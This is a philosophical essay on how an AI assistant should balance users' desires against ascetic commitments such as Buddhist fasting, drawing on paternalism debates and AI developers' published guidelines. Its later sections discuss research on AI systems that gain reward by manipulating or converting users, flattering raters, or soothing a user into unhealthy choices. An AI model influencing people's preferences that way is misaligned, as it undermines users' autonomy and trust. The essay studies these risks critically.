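A government sets one policy for many people and can only estimate what they value, but an assistant ordering a man's dinner can ask him, so it doesn't need to assume that his values resemble anyone else's. The first premise is also easier to defend for an assistant. A government can justify a tax to a taxpayer by saying that it benefits someone else, while the assistant has nobody else's interests to cite.

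An assistant can get permission in a way that a government can't. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. A professional philosopher knows he should be reading philosophy but is too weak-willed to stop watching television, so his wife forces or tricks him into reading. Hurka thinks the pressure could do him good. Sládeček replies that a man might accept this from his wife or his room-mate and still object if the police came to turn off the set. The difference depends on how much licence he has given each of them. The monk can give his assistant licence by asking it, after breakfast, to remind him about the fast at six, whereas the householder has given no such licence.

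An assistant's reach, though, is more like a government's than a wife's. In his late work, discussed in McClain and Fleming's *Dworkin's Perfectionism* (2015), Ronald Dworkin accepted that nobody escapes the influence of other people's ideas about how to live. He wanted that influence to come from millions of people making their own choices, and he objected to majorities imposing theirs. He still allowed governments to encourage responsible choices if they left the final decision uncoerced. A friend who talks the householder out of dessert is one influence among many. A company that builds the same advice into an assistant with a hundred million users has far more influence, and nobody elected it. So an assistant should probably be more careful about encouragement than Dworkin required governments to be, even though it has much less power to coerce.

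### The argument that people know their own good

A more familiar argument, whose best-known defender is John Stuart Mill, is that people know what is good for them better than outsiders do. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) finds two arguments in Mill, a utilitarian one about what produces the best results and another that gives free choice absolute value. Dworkin points out that the utilitarian argument can establish only a presumption against interfering with people's choices, because people are usually, but not always, the best judges of their own interests.

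The householder knows some things that his assistant doesn't, such as how hungry he is and how badly he sleeps on an empty stomach. But with a year of records, the assistant may be better than he is at predicting which dinners he will regret. The presumption that he knows best therefore weakens as the assistant improves, which makes it a poor basis for a rule meant to restrain the assistant.

The argument also can't settle the disagreement between the two men. If the Buddha's claim about craving applies to everyone, one of them is wrong, and neither can tell which from knowing his own appetite. A man may know better than anyone whether he enjoyed his dinner without knowing whether craving will keep him suffering through many lifetimes.

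In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius leaves more room for people to be mistaken about what is good for them, while still judging their lives by their own values. In her theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they succeed by the standards of their values, as long as those values suit them emotionally and can be realised together. She gives the example of someone with anorexia, whose pursuit of thinness conflicts with their health and even their survival. An assistant could apply the same test to a monk who fasts so severely that he can no longer meditate, and tell him that something had gone wrong without relying on an outsider's view of fasting.

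But Tiberius also counts staying alive as a precondition for realising any values. That makes sense for the person with anorexia, but the Witness, who may hope for a life after this one, would hardly accept it as a reason to take the blood. So even a theory based on people's own values may require a position on religion when a renunciation becomes dangerous.

### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

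Ronald Dworkin's argument goes further than the arguments from respect and knowledge. Under his endorsement constraint, as Sládeček quotes him, a person's life can't be better because of "some feature or component I think has no value". Will Kymlicka similarly holds that people's lives go better only if they lead them "from the inside", by their own beliefs about value. If this is right, trying to give people better lives than the ones they believe in is self-defeating. A fast that the householder thinks pointless can't do him any good, so even a convinced Buddhist would have no reason to impose it for his benefit.

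The constraint gives less support to the monk's side of the proposal. It rules out a benefit from dinner only if he sees no value in it. But the monk whose endorsement deserves the most trust says that the food is good and that he gives it up anyway, so the constraint allows that dinner would improve his life. It also doesn't show that fasting does him any good, because it makes endorsement necessary for a benefit but not sufficient.

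In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), Wilkinson rejects the constraint altogether. One of his objections is that, for some important mistakes people make about their lives, the constraint is either unbelievable or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Suppose a man thinks a medicine is worthless because he has misread the label. It is hard to believe that his mistake prevents the medicine from making his life better. Dworkin could exempt beliefs about value that rest on errors of fact. But then a Buddhist could say that the householder values his dinner only because he misunderstands what craving does, and the constraint would no longer protect the householder.

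Wilkinson also argues that the constraint gives no sensible answer when people change their minds about the value of their lives. He cites Derek Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own work as they age. If an old poet now dismisses the poems he was once proud of, it is unclear which opinion determines whether writing them was good for him.

Wilkinson's remaining objection is to Dworkin's main argument for the constraint, which appeals to integrity, roughly the value of living by one's own convictions. Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a transfusion despite his faith, and says the man's right of autonomy entitles him to it. Wilkinson points out that this man is choosing against his own convictions, so if integrity were what mattered, it would seem to be a reason to refuse him the blood. An argument meant to rule out paternalism may therefore support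 it, at least for people who waver.

The monk who asks for dinner at six is in the same position as this Witness. If a designer defends the proposal by appealing to the monk's integrity, that appeal is a reason to refuse him dinner. The designer then needs another argument, such as the monk's right to choose, to explain why he may insist.

A weaker version of the constraint is easier to believe. Hurka points to authors such as Kafka, who didn't think his own writing worth publishing, and concludes that an activity keeps some value even when the person doing it thinks badly of it. He attributes to Kymlicka the weaker view that endorsement adds to an activity's value. That would justify giving the monk's fast more weight than the same fast imposed on the householder. But Hurka adds that, on this view, an activity a person doesn't endorse can still be better than one they do, so the view can't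 justify giving the householder's fast no weight.

In his later book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin made each person responsible for identifying what counts as success in their own life, and treated this as part of human dignity. Even this may not help much in deciding how an assistant should act. *Does Dignity Help in Thinking about Paternalism?* examines how one adult may interfere with another, which is closer to what an assistant does than legislation is. It concludes that Dworkin's idea of dignity is too undeveloped to explain when such interference is wrong all things considered.

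The case for limiting renunciation to those who endorse it therefore rests mainly on the argument from respect. Unlike Dworkin's argument, it assumes only that the assistant has no right to impose a fast on the householder, so even someone who thinks the fast would do him good can accept it.

### If craving harms everyone

If the Buddha was right that craving causes suffering, an assistant that limits renunciation to those who endorse it protects the monk, who already has a teacher and a monastery to help him, and leaves the householder to suffer.

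A Buddhist could use an argument of Hurka's here. He imagines ten activities ranked from best to worst, with the tenth being bad and not merely worthless. Forbidding the tenth leaves people nine others to choose from. Moving from something bad to something merely worthless improves their lives, whether or not they endorse what they do instead. A Buddhist might rank the nightly dessert tenth, especially if the assistant suggests it.

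Hurka observes that people who want to ban homosexuality consider it evil, not just less valuable than the alternatives. Sládeček objects to this example because that conviction belongs to particular groups, often religious, and even many people who disapprove of homosexuality don't share it. The same is true of the claim that wanting dessert is bad. A rule of non-imposition is needed only because people disagree about what belongs in tenth place.

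This explains why the assistant shouldn't forbid dessert, but it doesn't justify suggesting one every evening. The best reply is that non-imposition still lets the assistant look after the householder in several ways. It can answer honestly if he asks what Buddhists think about craving. It can also stop creating new cravings in him, because most people would object to that whatever they think of Buddhism, and he probably would too if he knew.

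If the Buddha was right, the householder could understand and enjoy what the assistant is doing and still be worse off under the proposal than with a Buddhist assistant. Doctors who accept a Witness's refusal take a similar risk, since they may be allowing a death that benefits nobody. A defender of the proposal should admit this possible harm, but it is smaller than the harm of letting an assistant impose whichever general diagnosis of human suffering its developers believe.

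### A universal teaching as a personal option

A Buddhist teacher could object that the proposal misrepresents his teaching. He says that craving causes suffering in everyone, but the assistant treats this as a matter of the user's personal preference.

One objection is that limiting renunciation to those who endorse it treats the teaching as true only for them. The objection would succeed if the AI's weights measured how likely the teaching is to be true, but they measure how much authority it has over how the AI treats each person. Similarly, a dinner host who pours wine for everyone except a Muslim guest isn't claiming that Islam is true only for Muslims. She would leave his glass empty whether she thought Islam was true for everyone or for no one.

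This reply works only if the assistant gives both men the same answer when they ask about craving. If it told the householder he had nothing to worry about because he isn't a Buddhist, the teacher's accusation would be correct. How the assistant records the monk's commitment also matters. If it listed renunciation among his food and seating preferences, it might trade that commitment away as easily as a preference.

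The teacher may still dislike having authority only over people who have already accepted his teaching. But he would have little more authority in ordinary life, where he can persuade the householder to give up dinner but can't force him to.

### Whether endorsement restores the authority of desire

If a person's desires have no authority over how he should live, it is odd that his endorsement should have any. A fasting monk believes that the fast is right whether or not he wants to fast. The assistant applies the fast to him because he accepts it, and would stop if he no longer did. A critic could say that the proposal still gives authority to the person's will, but through his choice of a tradition instead of his desire for dinner.

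Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring gives part of the answer, because the monk's endorsement is a judgment rather than another desire. But the assistant still defers to that judgment because it is the monk's, not because it is correct, and it defers equally to the householder's.

A better answer separates what makes a standard correct from what entitles someone else to apply it. Whether an operation is good for a patient depends on her illness and the surgeon's skill, and she may consent to a useless one. Her consent permits the surgeon to operate. Likewise, the monk's endorsement can permit an assistant to apply the rule about evening food without making the rule right. He can think that the truth about craving binds everyone and still see why an assistant should ask before acting on it.

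A tradition could still reject the proposal to limit renunciation to those who endorse it. A friar who has vowed obedience can accept the proposal, because he chose to let his superior decide for him, and an assistant that follows the superior's instructions is still acting on the friar's choice. But a strict sect might teach that God's law binds everyone and that nobody needs another person's permission to enforce it. The proposal leaves open whether the law is true, but under it the law's truth would not be enough to authorise the assistant to enforce it. The sect's objection is correct to the extent that the proposal gives authority to each person's judgment about their own life.

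### Hersch on neutrality

Hersch thinks that no policy on well-being can avoid relying on a theory of well-being. For him, a neutral account has to be about well-being as a whole, give useful guidance, and not rely on any substantive theory of what well-being is. He argues that every attempt so far fails at least one of these conditions.

Hersch considers pragmatic subjectivism the most promising attempt. Haybron and Tiberius say that the major theories agree about the things that matter most to most people, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. Hersch replies that if policy is confined to these, the theories will all recommend the same things and pragmatic subjectivism is unnecessary. He argues that it is useful only where the theories disagree, but there we have more reason to suspect that people are mistaken about their own good, and without a theory we can't tell who is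 mistaken.

Traditions that deny the authority of desire are cases of exactly this kind. The early Stoics, for example, did not even count health as a good. So the proposal applies where pragmatic subjectivism would be most useful but, if Hersch is right, has the least support.

The best reply to Hersch's objection depends on why the assistant defers to the monk. If it defers because his values are good evidence of what benefits him, someone has to explain how we know the evidence is good, and the objection succeeds. If it defers because he is entitled to have his own standard applied to him, it can admit that he may be wrong, since a competent adult's right to make his own choices doesn't depend on a theory of what benefits him.

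This reply doesn't answer another of his criticisms. He points out that Haybron and Tiberius don't say how to distinguish personal welfare values from a person's other values, and he thinks nobody can do so without a view of what well-being includes. For example, a nun might give up marriage because God asked it of her. If we ask whether celibacy is good for her, she may say that this wasn't the point. Her celibacy might then not count as a personal welfare value, and a policy that promotes only such values would leave out the most important commitment of her life. The proposal avoids this problem by relying on the standard she accepts for her life, which covers more than what she thinks benefits her. But it then needs a broader version of the argument from respect, which must address whose standard governs a life as well as whose standard defines a benefit.

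The argument from respect isn't morally neutral either, since it rests on the premise that people's judgments about their own lives deserve deference. Clayton (2013), in *Liberal Equality*, raises a related worry about Dworkin: basing political principles on one view of how to live well threatens the political autonomy of citizens who don't share it. A designer who justified non-imposition with Dworkin's constraint would face this worry too, since a strict Stoic thinks that virtue is good for people whatever they believe about it. Under the argument from respect, the Stoic has to accept less. He can still think the householder is wrong about dinner, as long as he agrees that the assistant shouldn't act on that opinion.

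Hersch proposes a compromise between theories of well-being. He compares it to three friends who can't agree on which sport to watch. One likes ball games, one likes games without physical contact and one likes team sports, so they settle on volleyball. Hersch similarly combines one central requirement from each of three families of theories. For policy purposes, something counts towards a person's well-being only if the person experiences it, endorses it and isn't deceived about it. He calls the result "endorsed veridical experiences".

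The compromise works well for dinner. The householder and the monk both experience their meals and aren't deceived about them, but on a strict reading only the householder endorses his, so only his counts. This is the proposal's intended result for both men, and it doesn't require any weights.

The requirement that an experience be accurate works less well for the nun. She experiences prayer as closeness to God and endorses it, but the experience is accurate only if God exists. A policy-maker who applied the requirement strictly would have to decide whether God exists before counting her prayer as a benefit. An assistant that refused to decide would have to drop the requirement in religious cases, which are a large share of the cases the proposal is about.

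### Whether desire needs endorsement too

The argument from respect seems to apply to every account of the good. If an assistant needs a person's endorsement before it gives weight to renunciation, it should apparently need the same before it gives weight to desire.

This makes the proposal stricter for the monk. If he has considered the matter and thinks that craving gives him no reason to eat, the 0.1 weight the worked example left on desire is an outside standard, which the assistant shouldn't apply under the fourth premise. The assistant could keep the 0.1 if it was unsure how far his endorsement went, but it shouldn't reserve weight for desire on principle.

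A strictly symmetrical rule has trouble with people who endorse nothing. Most people have never considered whether desire has authority, and they would reasonably find it odd if an assistant asked them at dinnertime. The rule would set both of their weights to 0. Every option, including dinner and no dinner, would then score 0, and the assistant would have no reason to do anything for them.

The assistant can by default do what people ask without assuming that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well. Someone who says "order me dinner" has authorised the order, whatever theory of well-being is true, just as a customer authorises a waiter. This is a better default than treating desire satisfaction as the theory of everyone's good until they reject it, which would privilege the preference model and so conflict with the argument from respect.

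An assistant also makes choices that no one has requested, such as what to suggest, when to send a reminder and which option to list first. For these choices, it could rely on things that Haybron and Tiberius say most people value and are good according to the major theories, such as health and freedom from suffering. Hersch called pragmatic subjectivism redundant where the theories agree, but their agreement is useful to an assistant with no other guidance. The assistant should also avoid making the person want more than they already do, because someone who has never asked for new wants hasn't authorised anyone to create them.

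This default somewhat favors satisfying desires over renouncing them. An assistant that follows it will usually help an uncommitted person get dinner and will never put them on a fast. The practical justification is that someone who comes to endorse renunciation later can tell an assistant that has been following their requests, while someone who started under a default of renunciation would have to argue with the assistant to get food. But people brought up in a culture of restraint may find even a request-based default too indulgent, and the argument from respect doesn't prove them wrong.

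It also matters whether someone has no view on renunciation or has rejected it. The contented householder who has heard the Buddhist case and disagrees with it has his own standard, which differs from the monk's. An assistant can raise the subject with an uncommitted person who seems unhappy about their own cravings, as it might mention exercise or therapy, but it would be pestering the householder if it kept raising it with him.

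### When other people pay for the renunciation

A person's endorsement gives a tradition authority over decisions made on that person's behalf, but not over decisions made for people who depend on them.

Suppose the householder becomes a Buddhist, starts keeping the evening fast and asks the assistant that does the family's shopping to stop buying food for dinner. He has a nine-year-old daughter. The assistant should stop buying his dinner but keep buying hers. She hasn't endorsed the fast, and at nine she probably couldn't in the relevant sense, so the default for uncommitted people applies to her. If he believes that craving will harm her too, he is like the Buddhist who wants to help his neighbour by keeping food from him, except that his daughter depends on him for food.

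A father can limit renunciation to himself more easily with food than with money. If he wants to leave his job and give away his savings, the savings are legally his and the gift may be central to the life he has chosen, but his daughter needs somewhere to live. The assistant can give his tradition nearly all the weight when working out what renunciation requires of him. This doesn't weaken his daughter's claim on him, because her claim doesn't depend on what is good for him. If the assistant helps him plan the gift, it should count her rent and school costs as obligations to meet first. It should do the same for a parent who wants to spend the savings on a sports car.

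Lost opportunities can also harm a dependant. Sládeček discusses girls whose community discourages them from getting higher education. He thinks the state may widen their options and show them other ways of living, but may not penalise girls who know about those options and still choose the traditional role. A family's shared assistant could follow the same rule. If the parents asked it to hide university courses from their daughter, their endorsement of modest wants for women would not be enough reason to comply. If she looked at the courses and then chose to stay at home, the assistant should help her with that life.

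### What developers' published rules say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview, and to care about the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Under the constitution, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, the constitution says Claude should generally err on the side of that person's autonomy.

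The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, had a similar rule. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. By default, it should interpret those goals in terms of human flourishing and the pursuit of truth.

Both documents protect the householder about as well as the proposal does, because neither gives an assistant any reason to deny him dinner over a teaching he doesn't accept.

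The two documents differ from the proposal on the monk's case. In the worked example, the assistant didn't order his dinner, because the proposal gives his commitment more weight than his request. An assistant that followed either document would probably remind him of the fast, if it knew about it, and then order the food if he still wanted it.

The two approaches would be compatible if the weights applied only to what the assistant does without being asked. When it plans the monk's week, chooses which restaurants to show him or decides whether to send an offer at six, it could give renunciation nearly all the weight. When he asks for something directly, it could remind him once and then do as he says. This would also fit the argument from respect better than refusing him, unless he had asked the assistant in advance to refuse.

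The Model Spec's default is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Flourishing is a less partisan goal than satisfying desires, but people disagree about what it consists of. An assistant that assumed the usual modern picture of health, career and relationships would misjudge the monk. That picture is a reasonable guess for someone who has told the assistant nothing, but once the monk has explained how he lives, the assistant should use his account of flourishing instead.

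## When a person's commitment changes

On the first day of a 90-day retreat, a man tells his assistant to refuse him evening meals until the retreat ends. On the evening of day 40, he asks it to order him one. The assistant estimates that the weight he gives renunciation has fallen from 0.9 on day 1 to 0.2. It will have risen to 0.7 by day 90, though neither he nor the assistant knows that yet.

The worked example scores an evening meal +4 for desire and −6 for renunciation, and scores going without 0, so the meal's total for someone who gives renunciation a weight of *w* is 4 − 10*w*. With the weights the man gives renunciation on days 1, 40 and 90, the totals are −5.0, +2.0 and −3.0. Averaging the first two weights gives −1.5. If he asks for dinner on day 40, he gets it only if the assistant uses that day's weight alone, or averages it with his day 1 weight and counts it for more than five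 sevenths of the average.

The average of −1.5 could be a compromise between the man's earlier and later selves, who both have a claim. In that case, nothing the assistant learns will change it. Or the assistant may be unsure whether he has really changed his mind or is just hungry. Then 0.55 is its best guess at the right weight for him, and it may know much more by morning.

### A model with changing reward functions

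Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model cases like this one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model in reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Their model has a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change it. For the man on retreat, we can let the cognitive state be his weight *w*, so that the reward for an evening meal is 4 − 10*w*.

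When a person could come to have several reward functions, there may be no policy that is best by all of them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous". The retreat is ambiguous because the best policy by the man's view on day 1 is never to order the meal, while the best policy by his view on day 40 is to order it every night.

Their opening example is close to the retreat. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. They then add that the assistant was trained with rewards for Alice's future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She approves of how the assistant influenced her, though at the start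 she would have been horrified by it.

Two more examples show why a better formula may not help. In the first, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, he scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Afterwards, he scores being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI adds up the scores he gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps totals 100 (−100 + 100 + 100) and leaving him alone for three steps totals 30, so the AI converts him.

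In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will leave her energetic and glad of the nudge. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, but many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of what happens to Diana. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that the model's structure alone may not be enough to identify the right answer. Likewise, if the weight a man gives to renunciation rises from 0.05 to 0.9, he could have thought hard about suffering, or he could be lonely and have a chatbot that praised him every time he skipped a meal.

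### Eight ways to choose whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when a person's views change. Applied to the request on day 40, they come out as follows:

| Objective | Whose view scores the meal | Dinner on day 40? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The man's view at each moment | Yes (+2), if it leaves his later views alone | Rewards changing him into someone easier to satisfy |
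| Final reward | His view at the end | No (−3), if he ends at 0.7 | Ignores every earlier view, so any influence he ends up approving of is allowed |
| Initial reward | His view on day 1 | No (−5) | Locks in the first view, and can still change him as a side effect |
| Natural shifts reward | The views he would have had without the AI | Yes, if he would have wavered anyway | Can't help him improve on that course, and can still change him |
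| Constrained real-time reward | His view at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter the course of his views | Only if eating wouldn't affect his later views | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | His present view, looking one step ahead | Yes (+2) | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Whichever view the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Needs a moral judgment that the model can't supply |
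| ParetoUD | Every view he could come to have | No | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Under real-time and final reward, an AI can raise its score by changing the person who scores it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, and an AI can get a better rating by flattering them.

Under initial reward, an AI gains nothing by changing a person's standard, because it will go on using the old one, but it can still change him by accident. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that goes by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points a step by the view he then holds. A student who dreams of the monastery could be in Derek's position. An assistant that kept going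 by that dream might help him ordain and go on encouraging him long after he had come to hate the life. Natural shifts reward has the same fault, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to serve it than a far-sighted one.

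Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows an AI to follow a policy only if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing by every view the person could reach. The AI should then choose a policy that it can't improve by one view without making it worse by another. This rules out dinner on day 40, because dinner is worse than going without by the man's view on day 1. More strangely, it can also stop the assistant from ordering dinner for the householder who has never wanted to renounce anything. If some course of events could make him a monk, the monk's view is one he could reach, and his dinner is rated −5 by that view. A rule meant to protect people from influence would then impose renunciation on him because of a view he may never hold.

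Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

### The incentive to convert

The proposal makes the problem of influence worse because it ties the scores to what a person endorses. Suppose an assistant plans ahead to maximise the sum of a householder's daily scores, each based on what he endorses that day. His best day as a householder scores 3, and his best day as a renouncer would score 5. Converting him subtracts 2 points once, perhaps for a few uncomfortable conversations. Over ten days, the total is 10 × 5 − 2 = 48 if the assistant converts him and 10 × 3 = 30 if it doesn't.

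The two courses tie at 3 after one day, and conversion is ahead from the second day. Raising the penalty for conversion only delays this. With a penalty of 50, conversion comes out ahead after day 25. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. An AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to bring the change about if the average reward after it can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin.

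An assistant could come to encourage renunciation without anyone programming it to favour Buddhism. People who want very little are easy to satisfy, so an assistant rewarded for satisfied users would get more reward if its users became contented renouncers. An assistant could also have the opposite incentive. If a company earned a commission on every food delivery, its assistant would bring in more money by talking monks out of fasting.

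Comparing 5 with 3 makes sense only if a renouncer's points and a householder's points are the same size, which is as doubtful here as it was between desire models. A designer could rescale the scores so that each person's best day counts as 1. Conversion would then gain nothing on the best days, but most days fall short of that. The householder's favourite restaurant may be closed or his train home late, while the renouncer doesn't need a restaurant. If the householder averages 0.6 and the renouncer 0.9, converting the householder would still raise his average score.

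### When the convert approves

Later work includes *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which moves from single users to populations and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment and with differences between people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) come closest to the retreat in *Constructive Alignment*, where they argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should set limits on how the systems do it. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations.

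They propose five limits. One of them, "reflective endorsement", is based on how the person's preferences at the end rank the whole course of events. An AI meets this limit if the person, looking back, wouldn't prefer any readily available alternative.

On the retreat, this test can approve opposite decisions, because the man may come to approve of whichever one the assistant makes. Suppose that if the assistant refuses him dinner on day 40, he regains his resolve and finishes at 0.7. He then scores the missed meal at −3 and is glad of the refusal. If the assistant orders the meal instead, he gives up the fast, finishes at 0.1, scores the meal at +3 and is glad he ate.

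The test works less well when the AI caused the conversion. Suppose an assistant spends three months converting the householder by recommending books about craving, praising him when he skips a snack, and letting restaurants drop in his search results. By the end he endorses renunciation at 0.9 and is grateful. Going by his final preferences, he approves of everything the assistant did, as Alice did going by hers.

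Kanwal and Tran have other limits that might rule this out. "Inner coherence" restricts how much conflict an AI may cause between a person's wants, goals, identity and values, but the householder may well have less inner conflict after converting than before. "Epistemic integrity" forbids an AI from making a person's factual errors worse, but the assistant may have told him nothing false. Under "Empowerment", the AI should keep a person's options open while it is unsure what they want. That counts against converting him, but it would also count against helping a sincere novice take permanent vows.

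Their remaining limit, on the size of the AI's influence, is the most useful here. It caps the gap between the person's preferences and those they would have had under some baseline, both at any moment and summed over time, so even a slow conversion can break the limit. Suppose the householder's weight would have stayed at 0.05, and the assistant raises it by 0.01 a day. After 85 days it reaches 0.9, and the daily gaps add up to about 36.6. With a cap of 5 on the sum, the assistant would have broken the limit on day 32, when his weight was only 0.37.

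But the assistant's measured influence depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that for education it might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. A designer who took a persuasive Buddhist teacher as the baseline could find that the assistant had hardly influenced the householder.

Carroll and colleagues report a related dispute about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that they are better off. Richard Pettigrew answers that this standard fails if the nudge has manipulated the person's judgment, and suggests that they should approve both before and after. The householder would not have approved before, so his conversion fails Pettigrew's test. The test is sensible for an assistant that wants to change someone, but a good teacher whose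 pupil arrived unwilling would also fail it.

Once the householder has converted, turning him back would be a second conversion, against what he now endorses. The assistant should apply Colburn's test for covert influence and tell him what it did. If he still wants to keep the evening fast next month, the assistant should treat that commitment as his own.

### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

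The man on day 1 gave the instruction because he expected to waver. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a similar case with more at stake. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

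Parfit thinks she could reasonably refuse. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity. The psychological links of memory, character and intention can be stronger or weaker, like those between medieval and modern England. If they are weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, and since he no longer exists, nobody can release her from it.

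The retreat hardly fits this description. After 39 days the man has the same memories, friends and sense of humour. On the Complex View, he is about as closely linked to the man who gave the instruction as anyone is to himself a month ago. In such cases, Parfit says, most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from a commitment to him. The exceptions are when something clouds his judgment. If he has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging may not release you, because he is begging partly because he is addicted.

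The instruction also fails if we treat the man on day 40 as a new self. Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it, but also holds that one self can't bind another. The young Russian breaks this second principle when he signs away land that his later self will inherit. By the same reasoning, a man on day 1 can't commit another self to 50 more evenings without dinner.

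So the instruction seems to lose its authority either way. If he is the same self, he can withdraw it, and if he isn't, it never bound him. Beck points out that the links between the earlier and later selves may instead have weakened without breaking. The wife then keeps some of her obligation and the husband keeps some of his power to release her, and Beck says it is unclear whether they cancel out. The cases also differ because the peasants will get the land if the nobleman's wife keeps her promise, whereas nobody else benefits if the assistant refuses to order the man on retreat a curry.

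Clouded judgment can still support the refusal. Ordinary hunger at six o'clock is not the extreme stress, pain or extraordinary temptation that Parfit mentions, but it can still affect what the man says about the retreat, as it can for the monk with a menu open. That is a reason to ask the man again in the morning, and a much weaker reason to hold him for the rest of the retreat to what he said on day 1.

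### Dworkin, Dresser and dementia

Doctors face a version of this problem with dementia. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* describes the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might get after developing Alzheimer's.

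Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes "experiential" interests, such as having pleasant experiences, from "critical" interests in leading a life that meets one's own standards. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, he argues that Margo still has the critical interests she formed while competent, although she has lost any sense of her life as a whole. In his view, those interests matter more to how well her life goes than her experiential interests do, so even someone who cares only about her good should follow the document.

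Rebecca Dresser disagrees. She thinks doctors should consider the interests Margo has now. Dignity and privacy may matter greatly to a competent adult, but Dresser doubts that they affect the well-being of someone with severe dementia, and following the old instructions could do Margo serious harm.

Dworkin's argument about Margo concerns someone who can no longer form a view about her life. The man on day 40 still can, and he may have just formed a new one. This weakens the support that Dworkin's distinction seems to give the man's day 1 instruction. The distinction seems to fit because the fast is part of a plan for his life, and *Eudaimonia and well-being* uses the pleasure of eating when hungry as its example of satisfying an experiential interest. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a rough consensus in medical ethics that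 doctors must defer to the present decisions of patients who have the capacity to decide, and that advance instructions are for patients who have lost it. Dworkin, too, would let the wavering Jehovah's Witness have his transfusion.

The dispute matters more for an old monk with dementia. Suppose he has kept the evening fast for forty years, and now asks for supper every night because he has forgotten that he is a monk. Dworkin's argument supports refusing him, since the fast was part of the life he chose. Dresser's supports feeding him, since he is hungry and a rule he can't remember no longer does him any good.

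Dresser seems right here, and the monk's own tradition supports her conclusion without relying on her view of well-being. The Theravada code exempts insane monks from its offences. If dementia this severe counts as insanity, he breaks no rule by eating, and an assistant that refused him would be holding him to a stricter fast than his tradition does.

### Vows, trials and moods

The man's request on day 40 means different things depending on whether he began the fast as a vow or a trial. If he took a vow, he expected to want dinner at some point and committed himself anyway, so wanting it now is no reason to stop. If he was testing whether the fast suited him, his dislike of it is what the trial was meant to reveal, though he has learned less after 40 days than he would have after 90. An assistant that held people to trials as if they were vows would discourage them from trying such practices.

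He could also just be in a bad mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but might ignore others, and that it can't tell which is which without understanding what caused the change. If he says he has been thinking since last week about why he came, and no longer believes that craving is what makes him unhappy, that cause deserves attention. If he says only that he can smell someone else's dinner, the AI might ignore the change. And if he still thinks the fast is right but wants a night off, his commitment hasn't changed.

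Theravada Buddhism has long experience with commitments of limited length. In Thailand, many men ordain for a short time, often the three months of the rainy season, and then return to work and family. A monk can leave by telling someone who understands what he is saying that he gives up the training. If he eats dinner before leaving, he commits an offence, which he clears by confessing it, but there is no offence if he disrobes first. The tradition distinguishes leaving the commitment from breaking it, and an assistant could do the same by asking the man on day 40 whether he wants to end his fast or only to eat tonight.

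Catholic orders make leaving harder over time. A member normally spends at least three years under temporary vows before making perpetual ones, and needs a dispensation from the Church to be released from the perpetual vows. An assistant can explain the procedure to a nun who wants to leave, but if it refused to book her train home until the dispensation arrived, it would be enforcing her order's rules against her.

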